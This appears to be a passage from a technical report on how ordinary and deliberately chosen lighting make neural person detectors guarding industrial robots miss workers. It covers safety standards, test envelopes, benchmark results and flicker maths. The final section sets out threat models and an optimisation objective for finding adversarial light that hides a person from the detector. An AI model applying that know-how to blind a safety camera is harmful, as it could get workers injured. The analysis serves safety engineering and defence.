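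The pieces differ in how much light they reflect diffusely, meaning in all directions. The grey piece and the standard background both reflect 27 to 33 per cent, the black piece less than 5 per cent and the white piece more than 70 per cent.

A fourth piece is retro-reflective, like the strips on a high-visibility vest, and sends light back towards its source. The specification refers to the clothing standard ISO 20471, which sets a minimum of 330 candela per lux per square metre for light arriving at a small angle. An ideal matt white surface reaches about 0.32, so the strip looks roughly a thousand times as bright when seen from right beside the lamp. A worker's vest can therefore dazzle a camera that has its own lamp or infrared projector.

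The basic detection tests use four setups:

- a white piece on the grey background, called the typical test condition;
- a grey piece on the grey background, called the low-contrast setup;
- a black piece on the grey background;
- a retro-reflective piece on the grey background.

Testers repeat each setup at the greatest, middle and smallest operating distances, both in the centre and in a corner of the image. This gives 24 combinations, at speeds from standstill to 1.6 m/s.

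A grey sphere on a grey background does not disappear, because it is curved. An annex to the specification calculates the brightness of a sphere under a large, evenly lit ceiling:

I(φ) = I × (1 + cos φ) / 2

Here φ is the angle between straight up and the direction a small patch of the surface faces, and I is the brightness at the top. The side of the sphere, at 90°, is half as bright as the top. In an image taken from directly above, the sphere therefore has a bright centre and a darker rim.

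Contrast is lowest when the sphere's average brightness equals that of the background. In this model, the sphere's average brightness is 5/6 that of a flat surface with the same paint. The hardest case is therefore a sphere whose paint reflects 1.2 times as much as the background, for example 33 per cent against 27.5 per cent. The permitted range includes both values, but it also allows a 27 per cent sphere against a 33 per cent background, which makes the sphere on average only 68 per cent as bright as the background. A tester who wants the hardest case therefore has to choose two greys that give the 1.2 ratio.

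Even in the hardest case, the centre is 1.2 times as bright as the background and the rim 0.6 times. Stereo software can use these differences if the sphere is large enough in the image. When the sphere is only about five pixels wide, lens blur mixes the centre with the rim and removes much of the contrast.

### Why a sphere cannot test a person detector

The shape of the test piece depends on the body part being detected. Finger detection requires a cylinder 14 mm thick, and leg detection requires a cone that widens from 50 to 117 mm over a length of 1 m. Whole-body detection requires a 200 mm sphere, which represents the thickness of a body.

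This substitution works because stereo vision measures distance without identifying the object. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

Z = f × B / s

Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000, B = 0.1 m and s = 25, the point is 4 m away. At that distance a 200 mm sphere is 50 pixels wide. A person covers many more pixels and normally has more edges to match, so a device that finds the sphere will usually find the person too.

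The argument has limits even for stereo, because repeating patterns, such as a grid on the wall, can make the software match the wrong points. The specification therefore requires separate tests with critical patterns such as checkerboards, circles and grids. If a pattern destroys the detection capability, the device has to signal a stop for as long as the pattern is present.

A grey sphere cannot substitute for a person when testing a network trained on people. The network should ignore the sphere, and reporting it would be a false alarm, so neither result would show whether the network can find a worker.

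The sizes and greys of the test pieces also don't carry over to a neural network. In stereo vision, engineers can argue that a larger object is easier to detect than a smaller one, and that the black and white pieces mark the ends of a range. A network's performance does not reliably follow size or brightness in this way. Duque Suárez and colleagues found that their detector did worse when the room was brighter and the person wore a white helmet, although both put more light into the image. The test object for a person detector therefore has to be a person, or a substitute that engineers have shown the network treats like one, and the clothing and posture have to vary.

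### What the stereo specification excludes

Because the specification does not cover complex classification, a neural person detector cannot claim conformity by passing the 17 light tests.

The specification also excludes moving installations, such as a camera on a robot arm. When the arm turns, the background and the angle of the light change together, and a window can enter the image within a fraction of a second. This may happen in every work cycle, whereas a fixed camera may face the window for twenty minutes on a sunny afternoon.

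Further tests may be necessary for outdoor use, colour-based techniques, changing backgrounds or horizontally aimed cameras. Many person detectors use colour images, and factory backgrounds change whenever someone moves a pallet, so the listed tests would rarely be enough even if classification were not excluded.

The counterpart for single cameras, IEC TS 61496-4-2, does not fill this gap because it covers a camera pointed at a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard on the floor, under the camera's own lighting. Anything that hides part of the pattern triggers the device, whatever its shape. This specification also excludes complex classification.

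### What IEC 62998 adds

Where the stereo specification lacks a provision, it refers to IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), which defines environmental influences and tests for indoor and outdoor use.

The IEC draft that will replace it, also titled *Varnost strojev* (2026) in Slovenian, describes the older device standards as clear but limited. They assume typical indoor industrial conditions and adult body parts that a sensor detects by shape and reflectivity. The new standard applies to any sensor technology. Manufacturers must state the limits of use within which their sensor detects reliably and consider how the environment and other objects affect it.

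For environmental influences, IEC relies mainly on general standards such as the IEC 60721 series and gives more specific requirements where no general standard exists. The IEC 60721 classes describe conditions such as climate, dirt and vibration. They help much less with low sun through a blind or a badly dimmed lamp, so the engineer still has to define most of the lighting envelope.

IEC TS 62998-3 gives figures for part of the lighting envelope in an annex that lists how much light skin and clothing reflect, for sensors in industrial manufacturing. The ranges for clothing depend on the sensor's performance class, which runs from A, for very low risks, up to F.

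| Surface | Visible light, 380 to 780 nm | Near infrared, 780 to 1,100 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, all classes | 5 to 45% up to 550 nm, 7 to 65% above | 20 to 45% |
| Clothing on part of the body, class A | 5 to 90% | 10 to 90% |
| Clothing on part of the body, classes D to F | 2 to 90% | 2 to 90% |
| Whole body, mostly clothed, classes D to F | 3 to 90% | 6 to 90% |

The darkest clothing in classes D to F reflects 2 per cent of light, while a black test piece for stereo cameras may reflect up to almost 5 per cent. A laboratory using this test piece could therefore be testing with a surface that reflects more than twice as much light as the darkest clothing.

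The whole-body minimum also needs care because it is an average. The near-infrared figure of 6 per cent assumes that skin makes up about 5 per cent of the surface and that the person wears two kinds of clothing, one reflecting 2 per cent and the other 10 per cent. Someone dressed in the darker material from neck to ankle would reflect well under 6 per cent. The clothing data are also based on what people wear in public places. Under IEC TS 62998-3, manufacturers are to use other values where the risk analysis finds unusually dark work clothes or retro-reflective strips.

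The same document distinguishes between algorithms that engineers write from requirements and algorithms that learn from training data. For learned algorithms, manufacturers must ensure the quality of the training data and check how the data affect detection. They must also show that their test methods and objects represent the intended use, so a grey sphere is not a suitable test object for a person detector. For algorithms meant to make detection more dependable, such as filters that suppress unwanted signals, tests must cover the limits of an object's physical properties and values between them. Testing the values in between is useful for a network whose errors do not increase steadily towards the limits.

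### An envelope for one cell

The following example combines these provisions. A robot stands in a cell 6 m square, and a fixed camera 4 m above the floor points down at an angle. There is a window on the west side, the LED lamps dim to save energy, and someone does arc welding 10 m away behind a curtain. The allowed response time is 0.5 seconds.

The lower limit of 100 lx, the upper end of 100,000 lx and the clothing range come from the specifications. The other figures are illustrative, and an engineer would replace them with measurements from the cell. "Detect or stop" means the system must either keep meeting its target for missed detections or stop the robot.

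| Property | Limits for normal operation | Required behaviour outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminance | 100 to 3,000 lx on the side of the person facing the camera | Below 100 lx, stop. From 3,000 to 100,000 lx, detect or stop |
| Direction | Sun at least 30° from the camera's line of sight; no lamp or mirror-like reflection in the image | Stop while the sun or a bright reflection is too close to the line of sight |
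| Contrast | Clothing that reflects 2 to 90%, including overalls that match the floor; background up to 100 times as bright as the person | Stop if any part of the detection zone is uniformly black or white in the image |
| Colour | White light from 2,700 to 6,500 K; coloured light up to 10% of the illuminance | Detect or stop |
| Flicker | Modulation up to 30% at 100 Hz; LED pulses at 1,000 Hz or faster; welding flashes that add up to 20% to the illuminance | Detect or stop, including when the welding curtain is open |
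| Rate of change | Up to a factor of 2 in 0.1 s and a factor of 10 in 5 s | Stop within 0.5 s and wait until the image has settled |
| Spatial pattern | Shadows and patches of light with a ratio of up to 4:1, moving at up to 1 m/s | Detect or stop, including with striped shadows and projected patterns |

**Illuminance.** The position of the meter matters most when the sun is low. If the sun is 10° above the horizon and gives 20,000 lx on a surface facing it directly, the floor receives about 3,500 lx. An upright surface facing the sun receives about 19,700 lx, while the person's shaded side may receive only a few hundred lux of light from the rest of the room. A floor reading would miss both extremes, so the envelope specifies illuminance on the side of the person that the camera sees.

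**Direction.** The stereo tests place the interfering lamps outside the detection zone, and none puts a bright window directly behind the test piece. In this cell, a person can stand directly between the camera and a bright window. The engineer can use the date, time and window position to list the hours of the year when the sun will be within 30° of the camera's line of sight.

The contrast limit is a brightness ratio of 100. At 300 lx, a white wall that reflects 80 per cent of the light is 40 times as bright as overalls that reflect 2 per cent, which is within the limit. The limit excludes a patch of floor that reflects 30 per cent in 20,000 lx of sun, because it is 1,000 times as bright as the overalls. Normal operation also has to include low contrast, such as grey overalls on a grey floor, because nobody can keep a worker from walking across it.

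Colour temperatures in kelvin describe white light, from yellowish lamplight at 2,700 K to bluish daylight at 6,500 K. If the camera uses near infrared to measure depth, the envelope needs a separate near-infrared limit in watts per square metre.

**Flicker.** Modulation is the difference between the highest and lowest brightness divided by their sum, so a lamp that goes completely dark between pulses has a modulation of 100 per cent. For dimmed LEDs, the pulse frequency has to suit the camera's exposure time. With an exposure of 4.5 milliseconds and very short pulses at 1,000 Hz, each image captures four or five pulses. At 200 Hz, each image captures at most one pulse, and about one image in ten captures none and is dark.

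**Rate of change.** The stereo specification allows five seconds to signal a stop when dirt or a repeating pattern has only weakened detection. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 8 m in that time, more than the width of the cell. For changes in light, the envelope therefore requires a stop within the normal response time.

**Spatial pattern.** The specification's shadow test requires only a 2:1 ratio of light to shade. Sun through a half-open blind can produce 20,000 lx beside 500 lx, or 40:1, in stripes that cross the floor and the person. In the example, the robot need not operate normally in such light, but it must not continue as if the zone were empty.

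### Recognising when the light is outside the limits

A lighting limit protects people only if a breach is detected. General darkness is easy to detect from the image's average brightness, but local glare is harder. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a person at the far side of the zone might occupy 60 by 180 pixels, or about 0.5 per cent of the area. A patch of glare could hide that person while barely changing the average brightness.

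If the system cannot detect that the light has crossed a limit, the engineer can either prevent the condition physically, for instance with a fixed blind on the window, or show by testing that the detector still meets its target in the worst light that can physically occur. Writing "no direct sun" in the manual is not enough, because the robot will keep running when the sun comes in.

Only some of these limits can occur together. In this cell, full sun can coincide with lamps at their lowest setting, but not with complete darkness elsewhere in the room. Even with just a high and a low value for each of the seven properties, there are 128 combinations. The stereo specification mostly requires tests with one interfering light at a time, adding combinations where the supplier's analysis shows a need for them. For a neural detector, the envelope should name the combinations that can occur, such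 as low sun with dark overalls, or welding flashes in a dimly lit room at night.

A very narrow envelope can reduce both productivity and safety. If low sun stopped the robot for 20 minutes in every eight-hour shift, the cell would lose about 4 per cent of its working time, almost half the productivity gain that Bajrami and colleagues measured in their two factory cells. IEC TS 62998-3 warns that unsuitable limits can lead people to bypass a sensor, which would remove the protection in good light as well.

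The envelope also needs checking after changes to the cell. New lamps can flicker at a different frequency, a freshly painted floor can match the overalls, and moving a machine away from the window can let sunlight in. According to IEC TS 62998-3, "small changes of objects and the environment can be hidden" yet still seriously affect detection. The manufacturer has to provide a way to assess such changes and, for a learned model, to check whether the training data already cover them.

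## How ordinary light causes missed detections

Light can cause a miss at any point between the worker's clothing and the software that calculates the distance to the robot. The causes can last from milliseconds to a whole shift. In the example cell, the system has 0.5 seconds to report a person, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second, and any cause that lasts longer than that can spoil all 15 frames.

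| Cause | Where it acts | What the system loses | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | Sensor and exposure time | Outlines, through noise and blur | A whole shift |
| Glare | Lens and sensor | Contrast, or whole areas of the image | Minutes to hours |
| Backlight | Exposure control and dynamic range | Detail on the person | Minutes to hours |
| Hard shadows | Surface of the body and the floor | A continuous outline | Minutes to hours |
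| Clothing like the background | Reflection from the clothing | Difference between person and background | A whole shift |
| Sudden change of light | Exposure control | Detail, until the exposure settles | About a second |
| Coloured light | Colour filters on the sensor | Differences in colour | As long as the lamp is on |
| Flicker | Timing of the exposure | Brightness in some frames or rows | Milliseconds to many seconds |
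| Sunlight on a depth camera | Infrared signal | Distance to the person | Minutes to hours |

### Dim light

In dim light a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or more amplification, which gives a noisier image. If the light falls by 4.5 stops (each stop halves it), a pixel that collected 10,000 photons collects about 440, and its random variation rises from 1 to about 5 per cent of the count. To collect the original number, the camera would have to lengthen a 1 ms exposure to 23 ms. A person walking across the view at 1.6 m/s moves 3.7 cm in that time, which is about 9 pixels at a distance of 4 m with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A forearm 8 cm thick is 20 pixels wide in the same image.

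Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors on drone pictures of people in staged rescue scenes, not factories. They altered the pictures to imitate poor conditions. For low light, they reduced the simulated number of photons and added noise. They chose each detector's confidence threshold on unaltered images and kept it fixed, as it would be in an installed system. The table gives the share of 1,097 people that each detector missed. The rows below the low-light ones show the other conditions at their most severe level.

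| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered daylight | 12.1% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Light reduced to 33% | 58.1% | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| Light reduced to 13% | 92.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Light reduced to 4.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rain | 22.2% | 16.0% | 14.5% |
| Glare from water | 37.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Motion blur | 60.2% | 67.1% | 52.2% |
| Grey smoke | 69.7% | 68.1% | 60.9% |
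| Warm, firelit haze | 59.3% | 88.2% | 90.1% |

Reducing the light to 33 per cent would dim a 500 lx workplace to 165 lx, which is still inside the example envelope of 100 to 3,000 lx. At the darkest level, lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped. Average precision, which scores detection from 0 to 1 across all thresholds, fell from about 0.9 to 0.001 or less. Detectors retrained on milder darkness found 6 to 19 per cent of the people at that level, so the images still held some information.

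Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, found a much milder effect when they darkened driving scenes. At three stops down, or 13 per cent of the light, their detector kept 87 per cent of its average precision across all types of object. Their simulated camera amplified the signal up to 16 times, whereas the *AegisBench* images stayed dark. Their detector had also been trained on night recordings. These differences probably explain much of the gap, so a camera with fixed exposure and a detector trained in daylight is a particularly risky combination. Amplification has a limit, however, and at seven stops down the detector kept only 18 per cent of its average precision.

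The same study includes real recordings of people at night, again from road traffic. In frames where at least 95 per cent of the pixels were nearly black, a detector trained on the dataset missed 62 per cent of people, and 97 per cent of those who covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. A badly placed box also counted as a miss. The labels are unusually reliable for scenes this dark because annotators drew them on images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and works in much less light. With ordinary images, annotators may fail to label the same people the detector misses, which makes the miss rate look too low.

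The detector missed 53 per cent of people in well-lit frames, 9 percentage points fewer than in the dark frames. However, the two sets of frames show different scenes, and a detector using the event camera missed only 31 per cent of people in the dark frames, compared with 50 per cent in the well-lit ones. The people in the dark frames were therefore probably easier to find for reasons other than light, so the 9-point gap may understate the effect of darkness.

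In low light, the detector using the ordinary camera found 43 per cent of medium-sized objects that were nearly still but only 19 per cent of those moving more than 20 pixels per frame. This is consistent with motion blur during long exposures.

Darkening a finished image is a much less demanding test than using a dim room, because it doesn't add the noise or blur that dim light causes. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that predicts which part a worker is reaching for. Its accuracy fell only from 87.9 to 83.6 per cent when the researchers lowered the brightness of the images, but the system also used a motion sensor worn by the worker.

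Dim light can also degrade the software's estimate of a detected person's position. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Adaptation for Safe Human-Robot Handover*, measured this for a robot that hands objects to people. They recorded the position of a person's right wrist in ten consecutive frames and calculated the standard deviation along each axis.

| Camera and software | Light | X | Y | Z |
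|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSense with OpenPose | bright | 0.10 cm | 0.40 cm | 0.75 cm |
| RealSense with OpenPose | dark | 0.98 cm | 6.08 cm | 10.69 cm |
| Kinect with MATLAB | bright | 0.31 cm | 0.76 cm | 0.57 cm |
| Kinect with MATLAB | dark | 0.27 cm | 0.58 cm | 0.42 cm |

Applying the five-sigma rule for stereo cameras to the Z axis would give the RealSense system a tolerance zone of about 4 cm in bright light and 53 cm in the dark. Liu and colleagues attribute the Kinect's stability to its internal tracking, which uses earlier frames. The Kinect also supplies its own infrared light, so it loses less signal in a dark room. Ten frames are a very small sample, and a small spread does not prove that the position is correct, because a tracker can report nearly the same wrong position in every frame.

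### Glare, backlight and hard shadows

Glare reduces contrast when light from a lamp or window scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image. Suppose a pixel showing dark overalls collects 200 photons and one showing the floor collects 600. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 400/800 = 0.5. If scattered light adds 4,000 photons to both, the contrast falls to 400/8,800, or about 0.05. Software can subtract the scattered light if it is spread evenly, but the noise on the floor pixel will still have risen from about 24 to 68 photons.

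Backlight can hide a person even when the lens scatters no light. A 12-bit sensor has 4,096 brightness levels. If the exposure keeps a sunlit window just below the maximum, the sensor records all the folds and edges of overalls that are 1,000 times darker in only about four levels. A longer exposure would show the person but turn the window white, and the white area can spread over the person's outline.

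In *AegisBench*, simulated glare from water roughly tripled the miss rate. It also produced many false alarms, with those from Faster R-CNN rising from 33 to 655 over the 862 images. In a factory, such an increase would put pressure on staff to raise the detection threshold. The overexposed frames in the road recordings used by Feng and Zhou are mostly bright daytime scenes in which objects remained visible, so they do not show how many people a detector misses when low sun shines straight into the lens.

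The edge of a hard shadow across a worker's chest can be much stronger than the edge between the worker and the background, so the network may treat the body as two separate shapes. Shadows can also hide the worker's legs or make the worker's outline blend into a dark machine. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that bright overhead lamps in a factory caused reflections and shadows that made a vision model less accurate. But the model was detecting product defects, so the paper gives no miss rate for people.

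### Clothing that matches the background

Clothing that reflects almost as much light as the floor has a weak outline that noise can easily hide. Suppose a worker's overalls reflect 10 per cent less light than the floor. In good light, a floor pixel collects 10,000 photons and a clothing pixel 9,000. The difference of 1,000 is about seven times the combined noise of √19,000, or 138 photons. In light 100 times weaker, they collect 100 and 90 photons, and the difference of 10 is smaller than the noise of 14. A network can average over many neighbouring pixels to recover a large shape such as a nearby torso, but this works less well for a thin arm or a distant person.

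Two experiments with objects rather than people suggest the same interaction. In *The Power of Light* (2026), a detector found a cabin part in 65.5 and 71.3 per cent of cases in weak light against an empty background. Against a cluttered factory background, the rate in weak light fell to 11.3 per cent with one of the cameras. Stronger light with the same camera and background raised the rate to 72.5 and 78.5 per cent. Testing weak light and clutter separately would have missed the worst case.

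*COD10K-C* (2026) tests networks that outline camouflaged objects. One network's score for overlap with the true outline fell from 0.734 to 0.566 with added noise and to 0.549 with motion blur. Changes in brightness and contrast alone had little effect. This suggests that, for a worker in grey overalls on a grey floor, the noise and blur that come with dim light impair detection more than the lower brightness does.

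### Sudden changes and coloured light

Automatic exposure reacts only after the light has changed. Feng and Zhou simulated a camera whose exposure control has a time constant of 0.5 seconds, so about 37 per cent of the original error remains after that time. Suppose someone opens a door and the light becomes ten times stronger. If the control corrects the error in stops, the image is still 2.3 times too bright after 0.5 seconds and 1.4 times too bright after one second. The system in the example cell would spend its whole response time on badly exposed frames, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s covered 0.8 m.

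In one simulation, a vehicle with a camera drove out of a dark construction tunnel into sunlight. At the worst moment, 35 per cent of the pixels were pure white, and the detector found none of the three labelled vehicles in view. The exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later. The simulation included no people, but a robot cell beside a loading door could face the same change in light each time a truck arrives.

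Coloured light reaches a colour sensor's pixels through red, green and blue filters. Under an amber lamp, the blue pixels receive very little light, so they contribute mostly noise. Blue and black trousers can then look the same, even if a lux meter shows plenty of light. The camera's automatic colour correction may amplify the weak blue channel and its noise. It may also shift all the colours when a red warning lamp comes on.

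The haze results from *AegisBench* suggest that the effect of haze colour depends on the network. YOLOv11 missed 60.9 per cent of people in grey smoke and 90.1 per cent in warm haze, while Faster R-CNN did better in warm haze than in grey smoke. The same pattern appeared in a second set of aerial images. The two simulated hazes also differ in density across the image, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

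### Flicker from mains lamps

On 50 Hz mains, the voltage reaches a positive or negative peak 100 times a second. A lamp that follows the voltage therefore pulses every 10 ms, too fast for most people to notice. A 1 ms exposure covers only a tenth of that time, so a camera may capture the lamp at its brightest or its darkest.

Assume the brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave with f pulses per second. An exposure of length T averages part of the wave away and leaves this share of the flicker:

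r = |sin(πfT)| / (πfT)

| Exposure T | Share of flicker left | Image brightness, lamp with 100% modulation | Image brightness, lamp with 30% modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 98% | 2 to 198% of the average | 70 to 130% |
| 5 ms | 64% | 36 to 164% | 81 to 119% |
| 8.3 ms | 19% | 81 to 119% | 94 to 106% |
| 10 ms | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On 50 Hz mains, an exposure of 10 ms, or any multiple of it, covers whole flicker cycles and removes the flicker. The equivalent on 60 Hz mains is 8.3 ms, so a camera configured for North America will still record some flicker in Europe. A walking person moves 1.6 cm during a 10 ms exposure, which causes 4 pixels of blur in the example above. The image may also saturate in strong light.

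These figures describe a sensor that exposes all its pixels at once, so the whole frame becomes bright or dark. Many cameras instead have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows one after another. If reading all the rows takes 20 ms, the lamp goes through two cycles meanwhile, and the image contains two bright and two dark bands. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives a formula for the height of a band in rows:

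w = n / (2fT)

Here n is the number of rows. The paper calls T the exposure time, but the formula works only if T is the time to read all the rows. With n = 1,080, f = 100 and T = 0.02 s, each band is 270 rows high. A person at the far side of the example cell is about 180 pixels tall, so they can fit entirely inside a dark band. A short exposure makes the bands stronger, as *VDFP* (2026) also notes for video recordings of flickering displays.

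The frame rate determines whether a row that is dark in one frame will be brighter in the next few. The lamp flickers with a period of 10 ms, so at 30 frames per second it completes three and a third cycles between frames, and the bands move by a third of a cycle. In any three successive frames, a given row is therefore brighter than average at least once. At 25 frames per second, the lamp completes exactly four cycles between frames and the bands stand still. The mains frequency is never perfectly constant, so the bands do move, but perhaps very slowly. At 50.01 Hz they take 50 seconds to pass through one cycle, so a worker standing in one place could remain in below-average light for 25 seconds. The flicker would then cause the detector to miss the worker in every frame of an entry.

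Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, measured how flicker affects a YOLOv5 detector. They placed model people and cars under a fluorescent lamp and counted how many the detector found in each frame. Although nothing moved, the count changed from one frame to the next by up to 13.0 per cent of the number of objects. Under a flicker-free lamp, the largest change was 8.7 per cent. They attributed the remaining variation to the camera's automatic adjustments, such as exposure and gain. The figures show that flicker can make detections appear and disappear between frames, but they are not miss rates for people.

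### Sunlight on depth cameras

A depth camera that projects infrared light has to distinguish that light from the infrared in sunlight. Suppose a pixel receives 1,000 photons from the projector. Without other light, their random variation is about 32 photons, so the signal is about 32 times the noise. If the sun adds 100,000 photons, the noise rises to about 318 photons and the signal is only about three times the noise. Some stereo depth cameras can still match the natural texture of a sunlit scene, but plain overalls have little texture.

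In a system like Bricher and Müller's, the colour network may detect a person while the depth readings are missing or wrong. If the software ignores a detected person who has no valid distance, the result is as dangerous as if the network had missed them. The software should stop the robot instead.

Strong infrared light can also cause false alarms. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) tested small sensors that time the return of their own light pulses. The researchers took 100 measurements at each of four light levels with only the robot present, so the test could not reveal missed detections. False alarms rose sharply under a halogen lamp, which emits a lot of infrared, and the researchers consider the method impractical for a robot that moves from indoors into sunlight.

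### How an average hides a lighting condition

A benchmark's average miss rate depends on how often each lighting condition appears in it, so it can hide failure in a rare one. In *AegisBench*, YOLOv11 missed 10.9 per cent of people in daylight and all of them in the darkest images. If 1 per cent of the people in a test set were in such darkness and the rest in daylight, the average miss rate would rise to only 11.8 per cent. The daylight miss rate varied more than that by chance, from 10.9 to 12.6 per cent, when Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the same network three times. A buyer comparing averages therefore could not distinguish the failure in darkness from chance variation in training. Yet in a cell with ten entries an hour, if 1 per cent were in such darkness, one person would go completely undetected every ten hours on average.

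A detector's average precision can improve overall while getting worse in one lighting condition. When Feng and Zhou trained their detector on the driving dataset, its average precision over all frames rose from 14.6 to 27.1 per cent, but in overexposed frames it fell from 37.8 to 23.8 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the test frames were overexposed, compared with 70 per cent in low light, so the drop had little effect on the overall figure.

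A technician looking at the screen would not notice the problem either, because they would see a few well-placed boxes or none at all. In *AegisBench*, YOLOv11 missed nearly everyone in the rescue images under some conditions, but the boxes it still drew stayed close to their original positions. A test report therefore needs to give the miss rate and the number of people tested for each lighting condition.

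### Skin tone, posture and clothing

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of groups of people by day and night, but only for road traffic. The researchers ran eight detectors on street images and recorded which pedestrians the detectors missed. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The table gives the average over the eight detectors.

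| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Darkness increased the miss rate for every group. The difference between skin tones was not statistically significant by day or at night, and the miss rate at night was slightly higher for people with lighter skin. This is weak evidence that skin tone does not matter, because the night percentages for darker skin are all consistent with a sample of only 119 people. At that sample size, a miss rate of 44 per cent for a single detector is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

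At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was significant for six. The study does not establish why. Children's higher miss rate may come from their smaller size in the image, which could also make short adults or people far from the camera harder to detect. Miss rates varied much more between detectors than by skin tone or gender. At night, Cascade R-CNN missed 6.8 per cent of adults and PRNet missed 72.6 per cent.

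Other studies of skin tone disagree. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found that every tested model did worse on darker skin, but the differences between groups generally shrank in dim light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) artificially darkened images and compared 1,000 images for each skin tone. The detector found more of the people with lighter skin, but its confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither result transfers directly to a robot cell, where clothing may cover most of the body. Skin tone is more likely to matter for a detector that has to find hands or faces.

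The largest measurements of how posture affects detection also come from traffic. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5 per cent. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. People with straight legs close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people who seemed to be walking. People seen from the side had a miss rate 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind.

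A workbench or pallet often hides a worker's legs, and someone operating a machine tends to stand still, so both effects could appear near a robot. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not separate their results by lighting, so these cannot show whether poor light makes the differences larger. Street scenes also contain few people crouching under a conveyor or reaching into a machine.

Clothing has received some attention in industrial settings. *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection* (2020) describes a dataset of people in different clothing who share a workplace with robots, filmed from two camera positions. The clearest warning is still the helmet test by Duque Suárez and colleagues, in which the white helmet raised the miss rate by 45 percentage points under the same lighting. That is far more than any gap between skin tones or genders in the traffic data,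 although the test involved only one person.

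## How deliberately chosen light causes missed detections

An attacker chooses light for its effect on the detector, whereas ordinary light varies with the weather, the time of day and the state of the lamps. The attacker can keep searching until the detector stops reporting a person. Researchers have produced adversarial light with projectors, spotlights, lasers and infrared lamps, and have tested it mostly on models that recognise objects or traffic signs. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the light causes the intended error, which in a robot cell would be a failure to detect a person.

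### What an attacker would have to know and reach

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can access and wants. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can calculate how each change in the light would alter its output. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, assume an attacker who can submit images and read the resulting scores but cannot see inside the model. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, assume an attacker who gets no feedback.

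An attacker standing near a robot cell would usually see only whether the robot slows when a person approaches. Each attempt would therefore give a yes or no instead of a score, so finding light that causes a missed detection would be slow and conspicuous on the live system. It would be easier to search on a copy of the detector first, because many person detectors start from published networks and public training images.

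The attacker also has to decide where to point the light. Light on the person can add false edges to their clothing, but the attacker has to keep it on them as they walk. Light on the floor or a wall stays in place and can make the person harder to distinguish from the background. Light aimed at the lens can disturb the image wherever the person stands, but the source needs a clear line of sight to the camera.

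Most robot cells are indoors, so the most likely attacker is someone with permission to be there. That person could more easily cover the lens, raise the confidence threshold or disconnect the camera than use light. Köhler and colleagues similarly note that paint or physical force would be enough against a camera within an attacker's reach. However, light leaves no mark and can pass for a fault. People outside the building may also have a line of sight through a window.

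A worker tired of needless stops might point a lamp at the sensor to keep production going, with no intention of injuring anyone, much as people bypass other protective devices. This scenario is plausible but undocumented, and none of the studies discussed here reports an attack on a working robot cell. An attack on the camera would be most dangerous where the neural network itself performs the safety function, and much less so where a certified laser scanner stops the robot independently.

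### Searching for light that hides a person

The search for light that hides a person can be written as an optimisation problem:

min over θ in Θ of E_t [ max_i s_i(I(θ, t)) ]

- θ is the set of light settings, such as the colour of a spotlight or every pixel of a projected image.
- Θ is the range of settings the attacker can produce.
- t is one set of conditions: the person's pose and distance, the camera's exposure and so on.
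- I(θ, t) is the image the camera records under that light and those conditions.
- s_i is the confidence score of candidate i, counting only the candidates that cover the person.
- max_i picks the highest of these scores.
- E_t is the average over all the conditions considered.

A network often proposes several overlapping boxes for one person, and the detector still reports the person if any box scores above the threshold. The attack therefore succeeds in an image only when the highest score falls below the threshold. Zimmer and colleagues subtract the threshold from the highest score, so a negative result means the detector no longer reports the object.

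Averaging over conditions makes the light depend less on one exact image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, explain that a pattern that works digitally may fail in the physical world because a printer or projector reproduces it imperfectly, and the camera then records it with noise and blur, from a particular angle and in particular light. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of effectiveness in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. Patterns inserted digitally into images lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patterns printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90.

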